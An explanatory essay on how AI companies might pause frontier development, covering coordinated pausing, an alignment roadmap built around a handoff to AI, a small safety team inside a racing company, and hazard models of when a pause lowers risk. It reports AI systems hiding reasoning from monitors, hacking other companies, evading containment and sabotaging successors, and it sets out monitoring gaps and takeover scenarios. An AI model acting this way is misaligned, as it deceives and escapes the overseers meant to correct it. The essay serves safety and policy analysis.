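Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop whether or not others do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Scott Alexander opposes. The arithmetic above supports Alexander's position, since one company's exit delays the frontier by no more than its lead. But it leaves out the possibility that a leading company could persuade governments to act by closing its frontier programme and telling the public why, which nobody has tried.

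### Coordinated pausing

Before any of these pauses, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. The developer would notify its competitors, who would pause related work too. They would all study the capability, add safeguards and resume only once they met agreed safety thresholds. Companies could coordinate voluntarily under public pressure, by contract, through a shared auditor or under a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett already saw antitrust law as a major obstacle.

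No scheme of this kind is in force. The Hugging Face attack would have been an obvious trigger, and Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. But OpenAI and Anthropic each decided separately what to stop and for how long. Prompt notification was also missing. Google did not disclose until September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired. If competitors learn of a dangerous capability four months late, they may pause too late to make a difference.

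The closest current proposal is from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 22 November he called for limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Under the 2023 scheme, one developer has to build a dangerous model before the others pause. Pachocki's limits would stop all developers before that happened, so they need a measure that rises or falls predictably with danger.

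Pachocki suggests using perplexity, along with other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a small unit of text or code). OpenAI publishes its logarithm. If the logarithm is natural, this is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability is about 50 percent, but he doesn't know what they will be.

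A limit on perplexity alone would miss improvements from training done after pretraining. Zvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most progress in that period came from this later training. Companies also split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a METR employee, speaking personally, thinks a limit on perplexity would work much better than one on compute, since much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

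Pachocki has set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS' *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and the companies have announced no agreement. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed basing the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Existing cooperation is much more modest. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*.

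Work on embedded evaluators has progressed further. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed with Trump in September, supports similar steps. But Zvi thinks companies aren't providing the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Even so, in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a serious flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

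### The charge of commercial motive

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei asked the industry to slow down while his company, Anthropic, was winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the industry should not be left to police itself.

Share prices leave the question of motive open. Shares in AI companies fell after the September essay. Anthropic went public on 19 November. Eleven days later it announced its six-week delay, and its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. One day's trading may have other causes, but investors apparently did not see the delay as much of a sacrifice.

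In his defence, Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Zvi accepts that competitors copy good practices, but doubts that this makes up for the faster development, since Anthropic could still set an example from second place.

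Amodei and Karpf are closer on regulation than the dispute suggests. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants testers to have the power to block his own company's training. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, takes Amodei's worries at face value because the plan can be criticised without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

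Who would benefit depends on the kind of rule. A waiting period after each new model slows everyone by a similar amount and leaves the leader in front. A common ceiling on capability lets followers catch up while the leader waits, so it would disadvantage Anthropic and OpenAI the most. Both companies have now proposed ceilings, which is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, though it will be stronger evidence once a ceiling stops one of them.

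## One careful company with a lead of months

If nothing binds its rivals, a company can slow down without falling behind only for as long as its lead lasts. The most detailed advice on how to use that time is the alignment roadmap, a supplement that the AI Futures Project published with AI 2040. Its ideas come from Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, and Thomas Larsen. They call it a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than to a finished plan.

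Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of the next developer, American or foreign. Its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, including slowing down for several months. But they still lean towards going ahead, and would accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. Greenblatt and Larsen mostly leave aside the case in which the American government regulates AI companies as strictly as it can without losing to China, though their plan would apply there too.

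Greenblatt and Larsen think AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan. The company would sometimes go ahead knowing the risk is substantial, because it thinks leaving the next step to a less careful rival is more dangerous. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to behave much less sensibly than this.

### Four phases

The first phase, preparation, has begun. AI in this phase is too weak to be a major existential risk by itself and doesn't yet transform safety research. The phase ends when AI speeds up the labour in AI research more than threefold, or when it can do nearly all the work that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025.

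Anthropic may already have passed this point. Tripling labour less than triples the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. If progress grew with the square root of each, tripling labour alone would make it about 1.7 (√3) times as fast, which is the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI at Anthropic. The square-root rule is only an assumption, but the company's employees report much larger gains in their own productivity.

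In the second phase, mitigation, AI becomes very useful for safety research but also capable enough for scheming to be a serious concern. A scheming AI secretly pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate. The company keeps making its AI more capable while it builds defences and gets as much safety work out of the AI as it can. Getting good safety work from an AI is harder than getting it to write code. Companies can train AI well on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but much of safety research is conceptual, and a model can learn to write convincing nonsense about it.

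The pause begins when AI is just capable enough for a handoff. Such an AI could automate AI research and technical safety research, perhaps after some extra training in its weak areas. This threshold is only about capability, so the company may not yet have good reason to trust the AI.

The pause is meant to provide that reason. Researchers first have to make sure the AI isn't scheming, since a schemer could behave well in every test. They can't easily study schemers that don't want to be caught, so they would mostly practise on models they had made to resemble schemers and hope the results carry over. They also need tests of how the AI behaves and how well it does research that people find hard to check. They would train the AI on some of these tests and keep others back, to see whether it also improves on tasks it hasn't practised.

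Larsen guesses that AI at this threshold would speed up AI research by a factor of 5 to 100 (80 percent confidence interval), and he is quite uncertain even about that. The range is wide because nobody knows which skills AI will acquire last. If AI becomes excellent at AI research long before it can do good conceptual work on safety, the company will reach the threshold with a system that is already extremely capable in other ways.

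At the handoff, the AIs also take over strategic decisions and the response to outside threats. They need only be aligned, wise and competent enough to make the next generation better than themselves in all these respects.

Greenblatt and Larsen want people to make this decision deliberately. They expect companies to push capability past the threshold too quickly and then delay the handoff to keep people involved, until events move too fast for anyone to follow. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) gives an example of how people could lose control without ever giving it up. An army of superintelligences formally obeys a human oversight committee. Whenever the committee objects to something, the AIs patiently explain why the objection is wrong, and the committee eventually agrees. By the time the AIs negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterparts, the committee has stopped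 objecting.

In the last phase, the company's AIs still have to deal with its rivals. If the methods for building safe AI take little extra effort, the AIs can give them away and expect rivals to use them. If the methods take much more effort, racing rivals will ignore them. The AIs would then have to stay ahead while building each successor carefully, persuade governments to restrain the rivals, or sabotage the rivals' work. Greenblatt and Larsen's list of possible endings includes one in which the leading company takes over the world, which people outside the company might not see as very different from the takeover it was trying to prevent.

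### The case for spending the lead late

A month's pause produces more safety research if AI can do more of the work. Greenblatt and Larsen estimate that safety research would go about three times as fast, on average, between the start of the second phase and the point when AI can do all of a company's programming. It should go even faster at the handoff threshold. Since the company has only a few months to use, Greenblatt and Larsen would use most of them there.

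Greenblatt and Larsen's argument assumes, without saying so, that the risk of catastrophe is fairly low before the threshold compared with after it. They expect monitoring, restricted access and other containment to work reasonably well on AI of this level, even if it is misaligned. They would accept some extra risk of losing control early on in exchange for more time to prepare the handoff.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company that spends its lead early faces a 5 percent risk of catastrophe before the threshold and a 60 percent risk after it. Its chance of avoiding both is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38 percent. If the company saves its lead for the threshold, the later risk falls to 50 percent, but the early risk rises to q because the company hurried to get there. Its chance is now (1 − q) × 0.50, which is better than 38 percent as long as q is below 24 percent. Saving the lead can therefore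 be right even if it makes the early period considerably more dangerous, but only if it also makes the handoff considerably safer.

Christiano (2026) is much more pessimistic about the early period. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he warns that an out-of-control swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. In his view, the attack on Hugging Face in July followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. However, the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take full control.

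He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to pause later, when it matters most. A company with poor security and no practice in stopping might be unable to carry out a pause, so it may have to spend part of its lead early to make the rest usable. Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company prepare while it continues at full speed, which makes sense only if it finishes preparing in time.

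Harm done before the threshold may also stay hidden until after it. During this period, Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about a misaligned AI secretly making its successor loyal to itself, and next about sabotage of safety research. Either could lead people to hand over to a system that only seems trustworthy, without looking like a catastrophe at the time. Reaching the threshold without a visible disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the early risk had been low.

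### When to stop sooner or go further

Greenblatt and Larsen would stop before the threshold if containment stopped working first. They think people can probably contain AI somewhat more capable than a handoff requires, but they aren't sure. They would also stop sooner if the company's lead were long enough for both an early pause and a late one, which is unlikely when the lead is a year at most.

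Poor security is another reason to slow down early. If a rival advances mainly by stealing models and methods, it slows down whenever the leader does, so the leader loses little of its lead by slowing early. In the extreme case, American companies could match China's pace. Theft also makes it risky to save a lead for later. Suppose a company reaches the threshold with a six-month lead and a rival steals its model in the first week. The company loses nearly all of that lead, and the rival gets an AI that can automate AI research. If the company had used three of those months for safety research earlier, it would at least have the results.

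In other cases the company should keep going past the threshold. One is when it has a method that reliably prevents scheming in more capable AI too, but hasn't finished other preparations for the handoff. Another is when the AI's ability limits safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the bottleneck instead, because people must check the research before they rely on it, and a smarter AI would have to wait for them. The company might also decide that alignment is too hard and that it needs stronger AI to pursue an alternative, such as emulating human brains.

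The company would have reason to pause for longer if it saw signs of scheming, and more briefly if a rival were moving fast. If both happened, it would have to choose between handing over to AIs it distrusts and losing first place. Greenblatt and Larsen want a company that catches its AI scheming to tell the public, keep records that outsiders can verify, and use the evidence to press for a wider slowdown. They also warn that governments may remain unconvinced, and that the company might then keep using AIs it strongly suspects of scheming.

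Greenblatt and Larsen even consider giving up containment early to free resources for work on the handoff. The company would then rely on luck until the pause began. They see this bet as defensible only if the company has very little time and thinks early scheming is unlikely.

### Dividing the lead

The company can't spend its whole lead on the pause, because its AIs need some of it after the handoff. They will build each successor more carefully than a racing rival would, and so will lose ground. Greenblatt and Larsen say only that the pause should use most of the lead, but the arithmetic from the first section can show what the split might look like. If the AIs need m months after the handoff to reach a secure position, and progress at a pace v while the rival moves at pace 1, they need a reserve of

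R = (1 − v)m,

which leaves a pause of P = L − R.

Suppose the AIs need six months and can go at three quarters of the rival's pace. They lose a quarter of a month of the lead every month, so the reserve is 1.5 months. A company could then pause for about two weeks with a two-month lead, 4.5 months with a six-month lead, and 10.5 months with a twelve-month lead.

The last two columns of the table show how much safety research this time would produce, measured in months of work by people without AI. One column is for time spent during the second phase, when research goes three times as fast, and the other is for time spent at the handoff threshold, where the example assumes it goes six times as fast.

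| Lead | Reserve after handoff | Time for the pause | Research if spent in the second phase | Research if spent at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.5 months | 27 months |
| 12 months | 1.5 months | 10.5 months | 31.5 months | 63 months |

The reserve is the same in every row, so it takes up a much larger share of a small lead. Cutting the lead from six months to two shortens the pause to a ninth of its length, or about two weeks. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September gave it time to find and repair security flaws, but two weeks would hardly be enough to establish that an AI isn't scheming, even with AI doing most of the work.

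A company in this position could gamble on a smaller reserve, but it would be better to develop safety methods that slow training less. If the AIs could build their successors carefully at 90 percent of the rival's pace, the reserve would fall to 0.6 months, and the company with a two-month lead could pause for almost six weeks. The company can do the research on these methods long before the pause.

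The company also has to know how large its lead is. If it believes it is six months ahead but is only four months ahead, a rival will overtake it two weeks before its planned 4.5-month pause ends. This error is easy to make because rivals keep their best models secret for months. A cautious company would plan for the shorter lead and extend the pause if no rival had caught up.

People who work in AI expect companies to have less time than this and to use little of it for safety. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo polled an audience of about a hundred, some 40 percent of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how many months ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop AI more safely. The typical answer, by a show of hands, was a lead of about three months, with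 a third of it given up.

That would be a pause of one month. With the reserve in the example, a company three months ahead could pause for a month and a half, so even this reluctant company would use most of the time available. With a six-month lead, a company that gave up a third of it would pause for two months out of a possible 4.5, which is less than half. A show of hands is crude evidence, but the question fits the roadmap well because full automation of AI research is close to the handoff threshold.

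Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is about as long as the audience expected, but it comes much earlier. AI speeds up the company's research less than twofold, and Greenblatt and Larsen would use little of the lead at that stage, though on Christiano's view the delay comes at a good time.

### Using AI to gain more time

A company could also use its AIs to lengthen its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen prioritise this throughout the second and third phases. The AIs could develop better devices for checking what data centres are doing, search for covert projects, or build demonstrations that convince officials of the danger. They could also reduce the economic cost of a slowdown for governments, for example by speeding up industry in other ways.

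The most valuable result would be to move the company into one of the cases with more buy-in. Greenblatt and Larsen think it plausible, though not necessarily most likely, that the American government could be persuaded to help slow down other developers. A 10 percent chance of a five-year agreement is worth six months on average, as much as the company's whole lead in the middle row of the table. AI labour might shorten the work on Plan A's monitoring devices, but negotiations and elections would still take as long as they do now.

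The work also competes with alignment research for the same AIs during the same few months. Greenblatt and Larsen think AI may not be very useful for much of this work until well after the start of the second phase. A company with a two-month lead would probably get little from an effort that began at the threshold, so it would have to start earlier, with weaker AI.

Some of the proposals are alarming, such as having AIs design drones and missiles to destroy data centres, or defences against ballistic missiles that weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent. This might let a country extend its lead without racing. Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge the danger, including the chance that misaligned AIs seize the weapons. A rival that noticed the work could also attack before the weapons were ready, so a company trying to gain a few months for safety research could help start a war.

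### Letting a rival overtake

The company could instead stop making its AI more capable and not resume, even as others pass it. Greenblatt and Larsen call this self-immolation. It is close to what Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race and to the unilateral stop that Häggström supports, but Greenblatt and Larsen put more weight on what the company does afterwards. The company would move all its staff and computing power to safety research and give the results to whichever developer eventually carries out a handoff.

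This company doesn't need to hold any of its lead in reserve, so with a six-month lead it could delay the frontier by the full six months and continue its research after that. Using up its lead would also send governments and competitors a signal that is hard to dismiss, since few companies would give up first place in such a valuable industry unless they believed in the danger.

The main objection is that the rival may not use the research. Methods developed on one company's models may not fit another's, and a developer that is racing has little reason to adopt anything that slows it down. The company would also lose access to the most capable systems once other developers passed it, unless they let its researchers test methods on their models. Greenblatt and Larsen take the objection seriously but warn that it may be self-serving, because it gives every company a reason to believe the world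 needs it to win.

They think chief executives would almost certainly refuse to give up the lead, so the option is unlikely to be politically feasible inside a company. They still find it quite plausible that people will look back on it as the obviously right choice.

Pessimism about the main plan strengthens the case for dropping out. Suppose the risk of takeover is 60 percent if the careful company stays in front and 80 percent if its rival leads. Dropping out is then worthwhile only if the donated research and the public signal together reduce the risk with the rival in front by more than 20 percentage points. If the risk with the careful company in front were 75 percent, a reduction of more than five points would be enough.

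## A safety team in a company that will not slow down

If a company's leaders refuse to slow down, its lead gives safety researchers no extra time. The researchers have only T, the time until someone reaches dangerous capability at full speed, and they can't delay a training run or a release. They can still use that time as well as possible, or try to persuade more powerful people to slow the company down.

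In January 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described an AI company that will not slow down, where ten employees are seriously worried about a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The company occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, perhaps scheming least of all. Shlegeris contrasts it with a developer that would keep the chance of its AIs escaping in their first year of use below 1 percent, and below 5 percent even if the AIs tried hard to get around its safeguards. He doubts that even fairly responsible developers will meet that standard under competitive pressure. He finds it quite plausible that the leading company will be as careless as the one he describes, and very likely that at least some companies will be if many have powerful AI at the same time.

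### What ten people can get done

The company is informal, so employees can start projects without much permission. But the ten people on the safety team have little political influence, and they keep their jobs only as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. Any safety measure they introduce has to use few resources and be easy for everyone else to follow, because colleagues will get rid of anything that makes their own work harder. Shlegeris therefore prefers methods that keep the complicated parts inside the team.

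He sometimes imagines the team having 3 percent of the company's compute, which others who discussed the scenario found optimistic. A team of ten among a thousand researchers would get 1 percent if compute were split evenly, and a researcher with experience of Google would go as low as about 0.3 percent, because the company would value the team's work less than other research. The table shows what the team could do with these shares. It assumes, for illustration, that AI agents working inside the company use 30 percent of its compute, and that a second AI can check an agent's work with a twentieth of the compute the agent uses. Checking everything would then take 1.5 percent of the company's compute.

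| Team's share of compute | Time to do one day of the whole company's computing | Share of the agents' work it could check |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 days | All of it, with half the budget left over |
| 1% | 100 days | Two thirds |
| 0.3% | 333 days | One fifth |

Checking even a fifth of the work is useful against repeated misbehaviour. If the team picks that fifth at random and recognises any sabotage it sees, ten separate acts would all go unnoticed only about 11 percent of the time. A single act would go unnoticed 80 percent of the time, so the team would do better to concentrate its checks on the riskiest agents, such as those that can change training code.

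The researcher with experience of Google believes that almost every useful measure affects everyone else's work, but accepts that the team could probably check agents' work after the fact. Such checks don't delay anyone, and the company might find the results useful. But they can't stop an agent that the team catches sabotaging research. Someone with authority has to act on the team's report, and in this company that person may prefer to keep using the agent.

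The team might not see the most important work. In any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people, information spreads poorly unless managers make an effort to share it. A company that regards people worried about misalignment as troublemakers might stop hiring them. As AI does more of the research, leaders could also move the main project to a small trusted group that excludes the team's ten researchers. Ten safety researchers chosen at random would probably achieve little, so at least some of the team would need unusual political skill.

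The team will have no pause in which to invent methods, so it has to rely on methods that people prepare in advance, for a system that nobody has built yet. Shlegeris expects many more worried people outside the company than inside it, and wants those outside to develop methods that the ten can adopt on a small budget. If the careless company is far ahead, more responsible companies behind it could work on safety methods for the leader to use, even if that means doing less to reduce the risks from their own AI. If several careless companies are level, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company, since people elsewhere can do research that benefits everyone.

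The ten could also collect evidence of danger, since they work close to the most capable models. But a careless company could forbid this research or stop them from publishing it, and its leaders might dismiss similar evidence from elsewhere.

Employees who want to warn the public can resign and speak freely, but that leaves fewer people inside the company. One participant in the discussion, who has talked to many people who left AI companies, usually advises against leaving a company with very few safety staff. Resignations can be hard to interpret. Participants disagreed about which departures from OpenAI were protests against its safety policies, and one former employee said untrustworthy leadership had mattered but safety policies had not.

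Speaking to journalists anonymously lets employees keep their jobs. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful models, and some people at the companies wanted to stop training new ones. Politicians reacted quickly, with Senator Brian Schatz calling it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear directly from the employees. Speaking publicly would make their warning easier to check, but they would have to give up their anonymity.

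### Why the team may need a more capable AI

A careful company would pause once its AI was just capable enough for a handoff. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing off to AI only slightly more capable than that, partly because people won't be able to control sufficiently capable AI. A safety team in a racing company can't make the company stop there, which Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap treats as a desperate situation. The team might have to wait for more capable AI before it can finish even the basic research on whether a handoff would work, according to the summary *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*.

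A simple calculation shows why. Suppose it would take people without AI D months to find out whether they can trust a particular model, and AI makes that research s times as fast. Suppose also that the company replaces the model after G months' worth of progress at the old pace, and AI makes progress a times as fast. The team finishes before the company replaces the model if

D/s ≤ G/a, or equivalently s/a ≥ D/G.

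If D is 24 months and G is 6, AI has to speed up safety research four times as much as it speeds up general progress for the team to finish before the company replaces the model. At the handoff threshold, safety research might go six times as fast and general progress five times as fast. The team would then need four months to do 24 months of work, but the company would replace the model after five or six weeks unless it paused to let the team finish.

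Waiting for a better AI therefore helps only if AI improves faster at safety research than at other research. This could happen, because AI is still weak at the conceptual work that much of safety research requires. The team can also improve its chances by reducing D. If it prepared enough tests in advance to cut D from 24 months to 6, it would need only one month and could finish in time. Methods that carry over from one model to the next would help in the same way, since the team wouldn't have to start again.

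But a more capable AI is also more dangerous to study. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The team might have to wait for an AI that can do the research, and by then be unable to tell whether the AI is doing it honestly.

### A plan that allows three months of delay

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, imagines a slightly more cooperative company whose leaders believe they will build human-level AI by 2027. They will follow his plan but won't accept a delay of more than three months. He asks what he should tell them.

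Hobbhahn expected that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company without any loss of ability, which still looks plausible. The AI Futures Project's November forecast points to 2027 for a similar milestone, although no company has yet achieved fully autonomous self-improvement, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a more cautious estimate of a little under a 30 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, though this is nearly twice its author's previous estimate.

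Hobbhahn thought the company had to do at least two things to avoid a catastrophic default outcome. One was to secure its model weights and research secrets by the time AI could replace a top researcher. Otherwise a thief could run the AI without safeguards, or the AI could copy itself to computers outside the company. He wanted security to reach at least the fourth of five levels on a common scale, enough to stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.

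Companies seem a long way from that, judging by the AI Futures Project's assessment and the flaws that OpenAI's own agents found in September. OpenAI published new security guidelines on 18 November, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*. Hobbhahn had warned that some security measures might take years to develop, so a company would have to start work on them before they seemed urgent.

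His second requirement was that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, not be scheming successfully. The company would have to detect any scheming or keep it from succeeding. The AI might then do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year and help make the next system safe.

Much of Hobbhahn's plan for this relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He wanted companies to keep that reasoning understandable even if ordinary use cost twice as much, or high-stakes use five times as much. Smaller AIs would monitor the reasoning and the resulting actions. The company could also train probes, which are simple detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of scheming. Probes cost almost nothing to run. He admitted that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not accept the extra cost of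 readable reasoning either.

That part of the plan may already be failing. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources don't say how often this happens, and outsiders can't check their account. If it is accurate, a safety team that spent two years building tools to read models' reasoning could find those tools unreliable just when it needs them.

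Hobbhahn's alternative was control methods that work even if the AI is scheming and nobody can read its reasoning. He wanted roughly a hundred times as much of this work as Redwood was doing, with companies testing the methods on their most advanced agents. Companies monitor and restrict their agents, but Mills' sources say some models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. METR and Redwood also found a serious gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

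Companies have done more on outside scrutiny, which Hobbhahn considered important but less urgent. Anthropic, for example, has let in METR and embedded evaluators. Hobbhahn also wanted security teams to use new models to attack their own company's defences about three months before release. OpenAI did something similar during its September pause, though only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

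He thought the most important part of company culture was agreement among leaders on what evidence would make them pause, and a serious effort to look for it. Amodei's promise to stop if AI can't be built safely is much less specific. Employees at both companies told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to its delayed training run.

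OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down at least briefly, so they are also a more favourable case than the company in Shlegeris' scenario. The ten employees there could expect less of Hobbhahn's plan to be in place.

### Technical work or political will

Hobbhahn assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing and that governments would make no major changes. A commenter replied that this was reasonable but excluded work that could make governments act. The commenter suggested a second plan for short timelines, based on the assumption that technical work inside companies won't be enough.

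Under that plan, researchers would demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials. People good at explaining misalignment would practise this and answering objections, then talk to senior policymakers. Others would prepare emergency responses, ways to verify an agreement and designs for a joint government project, for officials to use if they suddenly became worried. Companies that had fallen behind would decide in advance whether to help the leader or push together for government action.

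The commenter expected the American government to be hard to predict, and it has been. The Trump administration opposed a slowdown but still restricted Fable 5 and signed a safety accord with AI companies. Neither step has given safety researchers more time.

People can support political work without expecting it to succeed. In *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (Axios, 2026), Kokotajlo says it is worth recommending "what would actually be good" even to people who probably won't listen. A participant in the AI 2040 discussion wants to put most of the effort into preparing for an unlikely but rapid rise in political will, because a government that suddenly wanted to slow AI would need a workable plan.

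To compare technical work with political work, suppose the risk of takeover is 80 percent if companies race, 75 percent if they race with good technical work inside them, and 50 percent if the American government slows everyone down. Technical work then lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, and a slowdown lowers it by 30. Political work is the better choice if it raises the chance of a slowdown by more than about 17 percentage points. No single safety team could expect to do that. A much larger effort by many people might do it, especially after a serious incident, but nobody can reliably estimate the effect.

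Technical work at one company also protects the world only from that company's AI, unless other companies adopt its methods. If four careless companies are racing, making one safer leaves the other three as dangerous as before. A government slowdown would give safety teams at all the American companies more time. But if political work fails, the ten people inside may be the only ones in a position to notice that an AI is sabotaging its successor.

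The ten therefore have good reason to stay and work on safety measures that take few resources while they can still influence the company. People outside the company have a stronger case for political work, because a team of ten with perhaps 1 percent of the compute can adopt only a few of the methods that outsiders develop. The ten can help with that work by collecting evidence that officials can check, provided the company lets them share it.

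Employees could also speak out together. In one online exchange, a participant doubted that even 50 employees of AI companies would publicly voice strong concerns, while another thought that 12 respected people at a single company could change what their colleagues considered reasonable. Far more employees signed the July letter, but they were asking for much less than a slowdown. Publicly calling for their own company to stop would be riskier, and in Shlegeris' scenario the ten could lose their jobs and their access to the models.

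## Mathematical models of how long a pause can last and when it reduces risk

A company that pauses keeps running the AI it already has, and that AI could cause a catastrophe during the pause. The pause therefore reduces risk only if researchers learn enough in the meantime to make up for this danger. The economist Gan (2026) works out when this condition holds in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), examines how long a leader can pause alone and how long two rivals can sustain a joint pause.

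Both papers take their main numbers from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project. It describes an 18-month race from automated programming to AI better than top human experts, which Gan calls the takeoff period. The chance of catastrophe in the example is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under strict rules. The papers' results are only as reliable as these judgments.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Part of the hazard comes from running AI of a given capability and builds up each month. The rest comes from each step to a stronger AI and depends on the size of the step but not on how long it takes. A pause stops only the hazard from new steps. Safety research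 reduces both parts by the same proportion, for the present AI and all later ones.

### When a pause pays

Let w be the monthly hazard of the AI that is running when the pause begins, m the monthly growth of safety knowledge, and d the length of the pause in months. After t months of research, the hazard has fallen to we⁻ᵐᵗ. Added up over the whole pause, this comes to

w(1 − e⁻ᵐᵈ)/m.

If researchers learn nothing, m is zero and the exposure is wd. If they learn something, the later months of the pause are safer than the first. The danger added by a 12-month pause is then equivalent to 7.0 months at the initial level if m = 0.1, and 9.0 months if m = 0.05.

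When development resumes, the extra knowledge multiplies every later hazard by e⁻ᵐᵈ. If A is the total hazard that still lay ahead, the pause removes (1 − e⁻ᵐᵈ)A of it. The pause lowers the overall risk if this is larger than the exposure it adds. Both sides contain the factor 1 − e⁻ᵐᵈ, which cancels and leaves

mA > w.

In this simple version, whether a pause helps does not depend on its length. If a short pause helps, a longer one helps more, and the only reason to end it is a competitor or some other drawback.

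In Gan's example, the AI at the start of the takeoff period is not very dangerous (w = 0.00235), and nearly all the danger comes later (A = 1.39). A pause at that point reduces total risk even if research removes only 0.2 percent of the later hazard each month. The table shows the outcome of a 12-month pause at that point for different rates of learning.

| Growth of safety knowledge, m | Months of initial danger added | Later hazard that remains | Chance of catastrophe |
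|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 100% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 9.0 | 55% | 54% |
| 0.086 | 7.5 | 36% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 30% | 35% |

The 40 percent is an input taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that the project's strict rules would work like a 12-month pause at the start, then chose m = 0.086 so that the pause would produce that figure. The other rows show how much the result depends on that choice. If safety research were a little over half as productive, the same 12-month pause would leave a 54 percent chance of catastrophe.

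### How much of the work must go to safety

A company in the example normally spends 50 percent of its compute on making AI more capable, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent on serving customers. Half of its safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers also learn from studying AI already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share s:

m = 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05)).

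Putting all the compute into safety multiplies the share by 20 but speeds up learning only 2.7 times. Setting mA equal to w and solving for s gives the smallest share at which a pause breaks even:

s = 0.05 × (2w/(0.086A) − 1)².

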